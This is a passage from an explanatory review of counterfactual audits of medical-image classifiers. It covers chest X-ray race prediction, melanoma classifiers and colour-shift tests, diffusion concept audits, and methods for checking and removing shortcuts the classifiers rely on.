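High collarbones suggest an AP image, and an AP image is slightly more likely to show a White patient, which matches the direction that StylEx found. Black and White patients had similar numbers of PA images per person, but White patients had about 31% more AP images per person. The imbalance may therefore come from repeated bedside X-rays of the same people, perhaps because of longer stays or different treatment. The panel had recommended checking the number of images per patient for this reason. The per-patient averages are approximate because the counts cover only 141,259 of the dataset's 162,639 images.

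But the view can explain only a small part of the classifier's success. PA images make up 31.1% of the X-rays of Black patients and 24.9% of those of other patients. A classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of ½ (1 + 0.311 − 0.249) = 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The race classifier's AUC was 0.96, so it must rely mostly on other information.

Other simple variables predict race little better. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, whose method Lang and colleagues adapted, reports an AUC of 0.55 for predicting race from body-mass index alone. Within groups of similar body-mass index, the X-ray models still had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.54 using tissue density alone, 0.61 using density and age, and 0.81 using the images.

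*RadDiff* (2026) looks for the missing information in another way, using a system that describes the differences between two sets of X-rays in words. The researchers trained a race classifier on 15,000 X-rays, selected those it labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence, and compared the two sets. The descriptions of the White set mentioned medical devices, such as implanted ports for giving drugs and breathing tubes about 3.5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. *RadDiff* concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive predictions of race.

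That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Devices were more typical of one set, but nobody removed a tube from an image and ran the classifier again, so the classifier may have been using something else that differed between the sets. The finding does fit the Boston counts, since patients with breathing tubes have their X-rays taken in bed. The StylEx search could easily have missed such devices because it discards coordinates that affect few images.

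Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, removed parts of the image instead. They trained disease classifiers on Boston X-rays, froze them, and tested how well a small added classifier could predict race from their internal features. They repeated this after blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, and after cropping each image to a box around the lungs:

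| | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, other hospital | Disease AUC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Lungs and margin only | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Removing the surroundings made race harder to predict at the other hospital but made almost no difference in Boston. Some of the clues that carry over between hospitals must therefore lie in those surroundings, but the remaining area around the lungs contains enough to replace them in Boston. That area includes ribs and part of the collarbones, so the experiment does not rule out any of the three attributes that the panel reviewed. The race AUCs are far below 0.96 because these models were trained to detect disease. The AUCs measure how much racial information a disease classifier retains, which matters for fairness, but they don't show how a classifier trained to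 predict race does it.

The view also doesn't explain most of the racial differences in the results of disease classifiers. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Among the Boston patients without a given finding, the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates differed by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays. The average racial difference was statistically significant in 114 of the models when only the hospital was taken into account. It remained significant in 102 when the comparison was limited to X-rays with the same view, and in 88 when the patients were also of similar age. Some of this decline may be due to smaller groups, in which a real difference is harder to detect.

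Changing the view of an X-ray while keeping the patient the same would test the collarbone explanation directly, but none of these studies does this. With the editor in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), an auditor could redraw a PA image as an AP image, run the race classifier on both, and see whether the predicted probability of Black race falls. The auditor would also have to check that nothing else had changed. The editor's evaluation accounts for the possibility that editing another attribute may accidentally change the view, and a StylEx edit that raises the collarbones could also do this.

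## Skin cancer classifiers

Melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, can look much like a harmless mole. Several research systems and phone apps try to tell the two apart from a photograph. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues audited five of them by asking two dermatologists to list the differences between redrawn images.

The audit used progressive exaggeration, which redraws an image to get a requested score, rather than a search through StyleSpace, so the benign and malignant versions of an image can differ in several attributes. In one example, a classifier called Scanoma gave the original image a score of 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The two versions differed in both the lesion's pigmentation and the brown dots on the skin around it, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed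 to the change in score.

### The classifiers and the images

| Classifier | What it is | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known research system from 2017 | Dermoscopic and ordinary clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Research system; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Clinical only |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Unknown |
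| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic only |

All five classifiers date from before 2023, so the findings may not apply to products now on sale. The developers of some other prominent systems declined to share their models. The team extracted the two apps' classifiers from their Android installation files.

The competition winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of the image, which took 720 evaluations per prediction. DeGrave and colleagues trained a version with three networks, which needs 24. In cross-validation, its AUC was 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the winner. The two classifiers probably rely on similar attributes, but the audit tested only the smaller one.

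The images came from three public collections. The team kept only melanomas and lesions that resemble them, such as moles:

| Collection | Images kept | Type | Skin tones | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 20,260 | Dermoscopic | Mostly light | Biopsy for about two thirds |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 889 | Clinical | Varied | Less reliable, from online atlases |
| DDI | 282 | Clinical | Varied | Biopsy for all |

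DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two datasets, ISIC and Fitzpatrick17k. They used a third dataset, DDI, only to measure accuracy, because it was too small to train a generator. DDI was the best test of accuracy because it was the only dataset known to share no images with any classifier's training data.

None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on DDI. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation with a revised account of the audit, suggests that the dataset's varied skin tones and rare diseases may explain this. The lesions may also have been unusually hard to diagnose, since doctors had found them worrying enough to biopsy. Weak classifiers are still worth auditing, especially when the public can download them, but an attribute they use is not necessarily reliable for diagnosing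 melanoma.

### Signs that dermatologists also use

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, on both dermoscopic and clinical images. The dermatologists recorded it in most of the pairs. The malignant version was usually darker in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and image type, all except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. This agrees with how dermatologists judge moles.

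Three other signs from dermatology came up repeatedly:

- A larger number of colours in the lesion usually went with the malignant version, and all five classifiers showed this difference.
- Atypical pigment networks, which are irregular meshes of brown lines, appeared in the malignant dermoscopic images for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD.
- A blue-white veil, a hazy patch that is a fairly specific sign of melanoma, appeared mainly for SIIM-ISIC.

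The classifiers differed more in their other attributes. This table lists each classifier's three most common differences after darker pigmentation of the lesion. "Skin" means the skin around the lesion.

| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Clinical images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Atypical pigment networks; pinker skin; fine visible vessels in the skin | Darker skin; number of colours; uneven pigmentation |
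| ModelDerm | Redness of the lesion; skin grooves; hair | Redness of the lesion; redness of the skin; pinker skin |
| Scanoma | Atypical pigment networks; number of colours; skin grooves | Number of colours; uneven pigmentation; redness of the skin |
| SSCD | Atypical pigment networks; patchiness; number of colours | Darker skin; redness of the skin; brown spots |
| SIIM-ISIC | Pinker skin; blue-white veil; redness of the skin | Darker skin; darker image; browner lesion |

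The exact order is not very reliable, because the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute differed and in which direction, but not on how often it differed. The dissertation compares their answers, but the 2023 preprint does not.

An attribute's absence from the table is weak evidence that a classifier ignores it. DeGrave notes that this type of generator cannot easily make large changes to shape, so it may rarely alter the size of a lesion. Dermatologists consider size, and a classifier might use it too. The audit also reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as stitches.

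Heatmaps would probably have missed most of these attributes. The team tried three kinds on the same classifiers and learned only that the lesion seemed to matter, which one kind did not always show.

### The surrounding skin and the colour of the image

All the classifiers also responded to something outside the lesion. Some of these attributes could carry medical information:

| Attribute of the surrounding skin | Typical direction | Possible medical meaning |
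|---|---|---|
| Brown spots | Depends on the classifier | Age or sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma |
| Hair | Benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | Where on the body the lesion is |
| Prominent grooves or a net-like texture | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Part of the body, age or sun exposure |
| Redness or fine visible vessels | Depends on the classifier and the type of image | A pink rim can accompany melanoma, but also some harmless growths |

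Brown spots have the strongest evidence of a link to melanoma. The dissertation cites a later study that found sun-damaged skin around melanomas more often than around harmless moles. But the established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma do not include brown spots, and some of the classifiers treated them as a sign that the lesion was benign.

Relying on the colour of the whole image is harder to justify. In many dermoscopic pairs, one version was pinker all over, as if the lighting or the camera's colour settings had changed. For SIIM-ISIC, the dermatologists recorded this difference in 42% of pairs. DeepDerm scored the pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The scores moved in the same directions when the team shifted the colours of real photographs.

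Photographing a mole under a pinkish lamp instead of in daylight would make DeepDerm more likely to miss a melanoma and Scanoma more likely to raise a false alarm. If pinkness were a reliable sign of disease, classifiers that had learned it should agree on whether it makes disease more or less likely. Their disagreement suggests that each one learned a coincidence in its own training images, such as a clinic with pinker photographs and an unusual share of melanomas. Some of the disagreement could also arise because DeepDerm predicts whether a lesion is malignant in general, while the others predict melanoma specifically.

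### Agreement with the dermatologists

DeGrave and colleagues compared the dermatologists' choices of the more suspicious image in each pair with the classifier's scores. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the dermatologist and the classifier agree, and p_e is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. The order of the two images was random, so p_e is about 0.5:

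| Pairs on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 |

Kappa was positive for most of the classifiers but negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which means the dermatologists usually picked the version that ModelDerm scored as benign. Pigmentation is the likely reason, because dermatologists regard darker lesions as more suspicious, while ModelDerm tended to score them as more benign in dermoscopic images.

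ModelDerm was trained only on clinical photographs, not dermoscopic images. Before classifying an image, it also spreads the brightness values in each colour channel evenly over the available range. This could change how a darker lesion appears in the classifier's input, though the team did not test whether it explains the reversal.

Kappa here measures how well a classifier agrees with dermatologists about whether redrawn images look more or less malignant. A high kappa does not mean that the classifier is accurate, because a redrawn image has no true diagnosis to check against. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both types of image, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

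### A melanoma that ModelDerm missed

ModelDerm classified one dermoscopic image of a real melanoma as benign. The generator redrew the image so that ModelDerm would classify it as malignant. The redrawn lesion was lighter and redder, with less hair on the skin around it. The original's dark pigment, lack of redness and visible hair may therefore have contributed to the mistake.

Dermatologists would not normally take dark pigment as reassuring, and hair is probably irrelevant. The redness is more ambiguous, and the researchers changed their account of it. The preprint compares it to the "strawberry pattern" of a precancerous facial growth. The dissertation drops this comparison and says the redness does not match the pink rim of some melanomas. It adds that the original may have had too few colours for ModelDerm to classify it as malignant.

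The image was the same in both versions, so even experts can interpret one pair in more than one way. To find out which change was enough to correct the prediction, the team would have had to run ModelDerm with the lesion only lightened, then with it only reddened.

Other mistakes were more reasonable. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark pigment and atypical network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it for the same reasons.

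### Darker skin or dimmer light

In clinical images, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference overall, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. Other researchers had already found that skin classifiers perform worse on dark skin, and this association may be a cause.

But the edits did not reliably depict a different skin tone. Sometimes only the edge of the lesion darkened, which made the lesion look larger. Sometimes the area that darkened was already in shadow. In other pairs the skin darkened evenly, which could represent either darker skin or dimmer light.

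DeGrave and colleagues explain why either possibility would be a problem:

- If the classifier responds to skin tone itself, people with darker skin will get higher melanoma scores for similar lesions.
- If it responds to lighting, the effect could still fall unevenly. Camera designers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin, so photographs of dark skin are more likely to come out badly exposed.

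Reflections also differed in a few pairs. These could matter for dark skin when someone uses a flash to make up for poor lighting.

The team tried to separate the two explanations by changing the brightness of real clinical photographs in three ways, but the results varied too much with the method to settle the question. The dissertation later said only that the precise explanation is unclear, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's claim that the audit "uncovers this bias in an untargeted manner".

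Even a direct response to skin tone might not explain all of the poor performance. Suppose dark skin adds 1 to every lesion's logit. A harmless mole with a 40% score would rise to 64% and cause a false alarm, but the lesions would stay in the same order, so the AUC among dark-skinned patients would not change. A low AUC within that group would have another cause, such as signs of melanoma that the classifier detects less well on dark skin.

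### Audits of newer models

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model with a separate setting for each of seven signs on a standard dermoscopy checklist. They raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the random starting noise fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's melanoma logit. They trained the classifiers themselves, so the audit does not cover commercial products.

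Raising the pigmentation setting increased the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the ISIC 2020 dataset, by an average of 3.12, and in all six trained on the HAM10000 dataset, by an average of 4.01. For comparison, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so these could not have learned to recognise melanoma. After adjusting for the normal spread of each classifier's logits, the effect in the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers was about four times the average effect in the classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

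These results support the finding of DeGrave and colleagues that pigmentation matters, but here too the edits changed several features at once. A separate model's measurements showed that the pigmentation setting changed the blue-white veil more than it changed pigmentation. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the effect to the veil, and larger shares to pigmentation and overall colour. However, all the measured changes together explained at most 29% of the variation in the logits, so the classifiers may have been responding largely to changes that were not measured.

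Changing only the target colour of an image also moved the logit, by 0.84 to 2.49 on average depending on the classifier. An increase of that size would raise a probability of 50% to between 70% and 92%. Darker images tended to get higher melanoma scores, as they did in the earlier audit. Again, this does not show whether a classifier would respond the same way to darker skin.

The two audits' results on pigment networks appear to conflict. The earlier audit linked atypical networks to three of its five classifiers, while changing the network setting in the newer audit shifted the logit by only 0.05 on average. The newer images were 128×128 pixels, which may be too coarse to show fine brown lines properly. The model that checked the edits was also poor at telling atypical networks from typical ones, with an AUC of 0.58 on an outside collection.

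Rahman and colleagues also tested their audit on control classifiers, each trained to detect a single sign, to see whether the matching setting had the largest effect. The first attempt failed for the blue-white veil. The veil was so rare that training images with high and low veil labels differed more in other signs than in the veil, and the control learned those signs instead. After the team matched the training images on the other signs, the matching setting had the largest effect for all 16 controls. The same was true for 12 controls trained on a second model's labels, which covered three of the four signs. No dermatologist examined the edited images, so the names of the signs depend on models' labels.

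Vision-language models need a different approach when the auditor has no list of likely attributes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that starts from about 20,000 common English words, plus some medical terms, instead of counterfactual images. The method estimates how strongly each concept affects the model's answer, and the researchers then test the most interesting concepts on generated or edited images. Because the method needs access to a model's internals, they studied OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023.

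Two of the top concepts were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a medical term for small bleeds under the skin. But the images that best matched them showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. To test whether the ink affected predictions, the team generated pictures of plain skin and drew purple dots on them. On dark skin, the dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy whether or not the prompt included example cases. On light skin, they did so only when the prompt had no examples. Whether the model relies on this shortcut can therefore depend on both the patient's skin tone and the prompt.

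The method also suggested that OpenFlamingo gave lower malignancy scores to lesions on the face, neck or scalp, and tests on generated images confirmed the difference. Janizek and colleagues argue that a counterfactual generator would have had difficulty detecting this, because turning an arm into a face changes nearly every pixel and makes it hard to recover the original image, as the generator's training requires. Their own test compared separate sets of generated backgrounds, so differences in lighting or skin colour between the sets could explain part of the effect.

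## Checking whether a discovered attribute is real

The claim that a classifier "uses eyeliner" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence. This table applies these meanings to three earlier findings: eyeliner in the haemoglobin classifier, a pink tint in the skin cancer classifiers, and collarbone height in the X-ray classifier of race.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Eyeliner | Pink tint | Collarbones |
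|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier responds to the generated edit | Its scores before and after the edit | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| It responds to the same attribute in real images | Real images that differ only in that attribute | Not tested | Shown | Not tested |
| The attribute is linked to the label in the data | Counts of the attribute among patients with and without the label | Not counted | Not counted | Indirect support from counts of AP and PA images |
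| Relying on it causes errors in use | Error rates where the link is absent, or before and after removing the cue | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A classifier's response to an edit doesn't establish that it relies on the intended attribute in real photographs, or that this reliance causes errors. The edit may have changed something else, or the classifier may respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs. Even if the classifier does respond to eyeliner, for example, this would cause few extra errors in a clinic where eyeliner was as informative about the label as it had been in the training data.

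### Shifting the colour of real photographs

DeGrave and colleagues were able to test the pink tint on real photographs, without a generator, because a program can change colour by an exact amount. They could not do the same for most of the attributes their dermatologists had listed, because no existing technique could, for example, add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

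They used all 20,260 of their dermoscopic images and a colour system called CIELUV. It describes each pixel by its lightness L\* and two colour coordinates: u\*, which runs roughly from green to red, and v\*, which runs roughly from blue to yellow. The experiment had four steps:

1. Convert the image to L\*, u\* and v\*.
2. Add the same offset to u\* and v\* in every pixel, and leave L\* alone.
3. Convert the image back and run the five classifiers on it.
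4. Compare each score with the score for the original photograph.

The offsets lay on a circle of radius 20:

(u\*, v\*) → (u\* + 20 cos θ, v\* + 20 sin θ)

With θ = 0°, a pixel at (30, 20) moves to (50, 20) and looks redder. With θ = 90°, it moves to (30, 40) and looks yellower. The team chose the radius by judgement, so that the change would be visible but plausible. To find which tints counted as "pinker", they measured the average colour difference in the redrawn pairs that the dermatologists had marked as differing in pinkness.

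DeepDerm gave pinker photographs lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. DeepDerm's fall of 0.17 was the largest change for any classifier. DeGrave and colleagues plot the other responses relative to that fall and report that the overall pattern matched the notes.

The results match in the direction of the effect but not in its size. The dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, but DeepDerm responded most strongly to the colour shift. These results can differ because the dermatologists' counts reflect more than a classifier's sensitivity.

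A fall of 0.17 could matter in practice. A melanoma's score would drop from 0.60 to 0.43, for example, and a warning set to appear at 0.50 would disappear. But the experiment measured scores and did not count how many diagnoses became wrong.

DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that "pinker background skin" meant a change in lighting or colour balance. This goes slightly too far. The shift coloured the lesion as well as the skin, so it shows that tinting the whole picture is enough to change the score, but not what would happen if only the skin became pinker.

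The equivalent test for eyeliner would be to photograph the same patients before and after they removed their make-up. This would be a controlled experiment like the matched faces in the bias audits, but with real people. Lang and colleagues suggest having patients remove make-up and jewellery before a photograph as standard procedure, though they add that patients may not be keen. They propose this to collect cleaner data, but a clinic that also took a photograph beforehand would have the pairs needed for the test.

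### Correlated in the data, used by the classifier

An attribute's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses it. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers for 40 facial attributes. They edited photographs by following one classifier's gradient through the code of an autoencoder, until its score had fallen by 0.6 or started to rise. They then ran the other classifiers on the edited images and calculated:

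relative change = change in the other classifier's score / change in the first classifier's score

If the score for "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the score for "arched eyebrows" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means that the edit hardly changed the second classifier's score.

"Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but edits made for one had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels, yet the edits affected both. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced this second correlation. Another possible explanation is that the edits were entangled, so that an edit to the nose also changed the mouth.

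To check the method, they planted a shortcut by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's score to the smile classifier's score. On an example face, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test, because they used the same eyebrow classifier to plant the shortcut and to detect it.

The second classifier may also respond to something other than what it is named for. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both return lower scores for pictures of beaches. An edit that adds a beach lowers both scores, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the cow classifier responds to chickens.

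### Extra outputs for sex and age

Lang and colleagues built a similar check into most of their medical classifiers. Each was a *multi-headed* classifier, a shared network with separate outputs for the condition, the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60. The generator received all the outputs, and its classifier loss was the sum of the errors in all of them. The classifier that predicted sex from retinal images had only age as an extra output.

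The extra outputs revealed the link between eyeliner and predicted sex. Such a link is a useful warning of confounding, but it leaves several questions open:

- A genuine sign of disease can also move both predictions. If anaemia is more common among the women in the data, paler eye vessels could raise the predicted probability of both low haemoglobin and female sex.
- The age output only separates patients over 60 from everyone else. It can't test the panel's suggestion about women of reproductive age, because it treats women of 35 and 55 alike.
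- Learning to predict sex may have taught the shared network to detect eyeliner, which then became available for predicting haemoglobin. A classifier trained on haemoglobin alone might rely on eyeliner less.
- The outputs cannot reveal confounders that nobody included, such as the hospital or the camera.

Patients' records could show whether eyeliner carries any information beyond sex. In this invented example, it appears to be linked to low haemoglobin only because the people who wear it are women:

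| Low haemoglobin among | Wearing eyeliner | Not wearing eyeliner |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 of 500 (12%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Men | No such patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 500 (12%) | 100 of 1,500 (6.7%) |

To make such a table, someone would have to label eyeliner in a large sample of the photographs. Lang and colleagues report no such count.

### Edits made without a classifier

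No classifier guides the StyleGAN2 edits in the method that He and Gori published in August 2026, so the changes reflect differences between two sets of images. For brain scans with and without tumours, it works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each scan into a code *w*.
2. A second network, the *separator*, splits *w* into a common part *c* and a particular part *p*, which should add up to *w*.
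3. One opponent network tries to tell from *c* which set the scan came from. Another tries to predict *p* from *c*. The separator learns to make both of them fail.
4. The generator combines the common part of one scan with the particular part of a scan from the other set. This can remove a tumour from a patient's scan while keeping the rest of the anatomy.

The opponents are necessary because the separator could otherwise put almost everything into *c* and still satisfy the second step. Adding the opponent that predicts *p* raised the share of swapped brain scans that a test classifier assigned to the intended set from 64% to 94%.

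The separation was good but incomplete. A simple model could identify the set 95% of the time from *p* and 58% of the time from *c*, where chance is 50%. He and Gori acknowledge that their method is not *identifiable*, meaning the images alone do not determine a single correct way to split the codes.

An auditor could run this method and StylEx on the same images and labels, then compare what changes:

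| Classifier responds to the attribute | Attribute differs between the two sets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The classifier learned a difference that exists in the data, for good or bad reasons |
| Yes | No | The classifier has a sensitivity that the data do not explain, or the edit is entangled |
| No | Yes | The information was available, but the classifier does not use it or the search missed it |
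| No | No | The attribute probably doesn't matter, unless both generators fail to draw it |

Eyeliner would probably fall in the first row, and the link between pointy noses and smiling in the second. No published study seems to have made this comparison. One difficulty is that swapping *p* simultaneously changes everything that differs between the sets. If both methods used the same generator, the auditor could put the change in *p* through the generator's affine maps to get the resulting change in every style coordinate, then check whether the coordinates AttFind selected were among those that changed most.

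### Training the generator again

An attribute could also be an artifact of one generator's training. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by retraining generators independently. The same attributes still differed between the benign and malignant images, so the researchers used a single generator for each combination of classifier and dataset.

This makes it unlikely that their main findings came from one lucky or unlucky run. But the repeated generators had the same design and learned from the same images, so they would share any systematic weakness, such as difficulty in changing a lesion's shape.

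Lang and colleagues report no repeat of this kind for the medical StylEx generators. One of the replication teams repeated the search for perceived age, but it used a generator's existing weights, which doesn't test this. Two StylEx generators are also harder to compare than redrawn pairs, because style coordinate 3,000 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 3,000 in the other. An auditor would have to match coordinates by what they change in the same photographs.

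### Why the edits do not establish causes

An edit is an experiment on the classifier, not on the disease. Lang and colleagues say that their method was not designed to show whether an attribute and a disease are causally related, and that three standard assumptions for estimating causes from observed data do not hold:

- *Consistency* means that the supposed cause is well enough defined for its effect to have one meaning. "Paler eyelid margin" fails this test if gland disease, medicines and make-up can all produce it, because each might have a different relation to blood sugar.
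- *Exchangeability* means that the groups being compared would have had the same outcomes if their exposure had been the same. People who wear eyeliner and people who don't differ in sex, age and much else.
- *Positivity* means that every kind of patient has some chance of being in each group. In the invented example above, no men wear eyeliner, so the data contain no information about haemoglobin in men who do.

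They add that a cause has to come before its effect, and their method does not establish the order. For example, a classifier can use paleness around the eye to predict low haemoglobin, but the paleness is a result of anaemia, not its cause.

He and Gori make the same point about edits made without a classifier. They write that causes generally can't be identified from one kind of observational data without strong assumptions, and they suggest adding prior knowledge or following patients over time.

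### When the search finds nothing

An audit can miss an attribute that the classifier relies on. An attribute reaches the audit's list only if the generator can produce it, the search tests it, its effect passes the threshold, someone selects it for review, and an expert recognises it. If an attribute had an 80% chance of passing each of these five steps, it would have only a 33% chance of passing them all.

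The first step can fail even for ordinary subjects. Cohen and colleagues had trouble editing images of birds, probably because they used an autoencoder trained on a broad collection of photographs rather than on birds specifically.

Planting known shortcuts is one way to estimate how many a search would miss. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with StyleSpace edits in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*. They trained a classifier of perceived age on 10,000 photographs of young people with a fringe and 10,000 of older people without one, but only 100 of young people without a fringe and 100 of older people with one. Their method measured how much each attribute could change the classifier's probability, and the fringe changed it most. They report similar success with other planted shortcuts.

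The test left out the hardest part of finding an unknown shortcut, because the method edits only attributes that the user lists in words, and the list included a fringe. The image-and-text model CLIP then identifies the style coordinates for each word. A user who did not think to list eyeliner would not find it this way.

An auditor therefore has to test an attribute directly before claiming that a classifier ignores it. The colour-shift experiment is a good example of such a test, since a very small change in score across 20,260 photographs would have been strong evidence that a classifier ignored tints of that size.

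### Removing a cue and measuring the errors

No published study seems to have taken an attribute found by StylEx, removed the classifier's reliance on it, and measured the errors on real images before and after. Lang and colleagues suggest retraining on different data or with a different training method, but do not report trying it.

Among the studies that edit StyleSpace, Luo and colleagues come closest. They retrained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary photographs and edited images, labeling each edited image with the classifier's original prediction for the unedited version. The classifier of perceived age kept its prediction for only 20% of the edited test images before retraining and 97% after. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, from 86.1% to 86.3%. For a classifier of big lips, the share of predictions kept rose from 14% to 99%, and accuracy from 74.4% to 75.4%.

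The retrained classifiers became much less sensitive to this kind of edit, but the experiment doesn't show that they would make fewer mistakes in use. The ordinary test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a shortcut would work equally well on both. The edits also changed several attributes at once, so the results don't show the effect of removing any one of them.

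Cohen and colleagues provide better evidence that relying on a shortcut causes errors, although they chose shortcuts that researchers already knew about. In one task, a classifier has to separate waterbirds from land birds, but most of the waterbirds in its training images appear against water. In another, it has to detect blond hair, which is linked to sex in the training data. Cohen and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained by methods intended to reduce such reliance:

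| Task | Training | Relative change with the shortcut | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, shortcut is water | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Waterbird, shortcut is water | GroupDRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Waterbird, shortcut is water | JTT | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair, shortcut is sex | Ordinary | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| Blond hair, shortcut is sex | GroupDRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair, shortcut is sex | Ordinary, separate comparison | −0.081 | 0.77 |
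| Blond hair, shortcut is sex | FLAC | −0.039 | 0.93 |

GroupDRO and FLAC reduced the size of the relative change and improved the AUC. JTT increased the relative change and lowered the AUC. The AUCs come from test images chosen so that the shortcut would mislead the classifier, such as blond men, so the improvement on a normal mix of photographs would probably be smaller. The training methods may also have improved the classifiers in other ways.

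Retraining on edited images requires an editor that removes only the cue. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) warns that generators can reproduce correlations from their training data, so an edit meant to remove a pacemaker might also make the heart smaller. To reduce this risk in medical images, its method learns what the shortcut looks like from images of diseased patients only and limits the edit to part of the image. The paper uses the edited images to detect whether a classifier relies on shortcuts and leaves retraining on them to future work.

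In *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a teacher, which can be a person, checks whether each edited image that changed the classifier's prediction really shows the new class. If only the shortcut has changed, the image keeps its original label, and the classifier can learn from it. The process can run for several rounds. The share of edits that really show the new class, called the *feedback accuracy*, indicates how much the classifier still relies on shortcuts.

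*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found a new shortcut, repaired the classifier and measured the result, although its image editor was not a GAN. The classifier, which separates freight cars from passenger cars on railways, relied on the tracks. After the repair, average accuracy across groups of images defined by the tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This removed about a fifth of the errors, which suggests that the tracks had caused some of the mistakes but not most of them.
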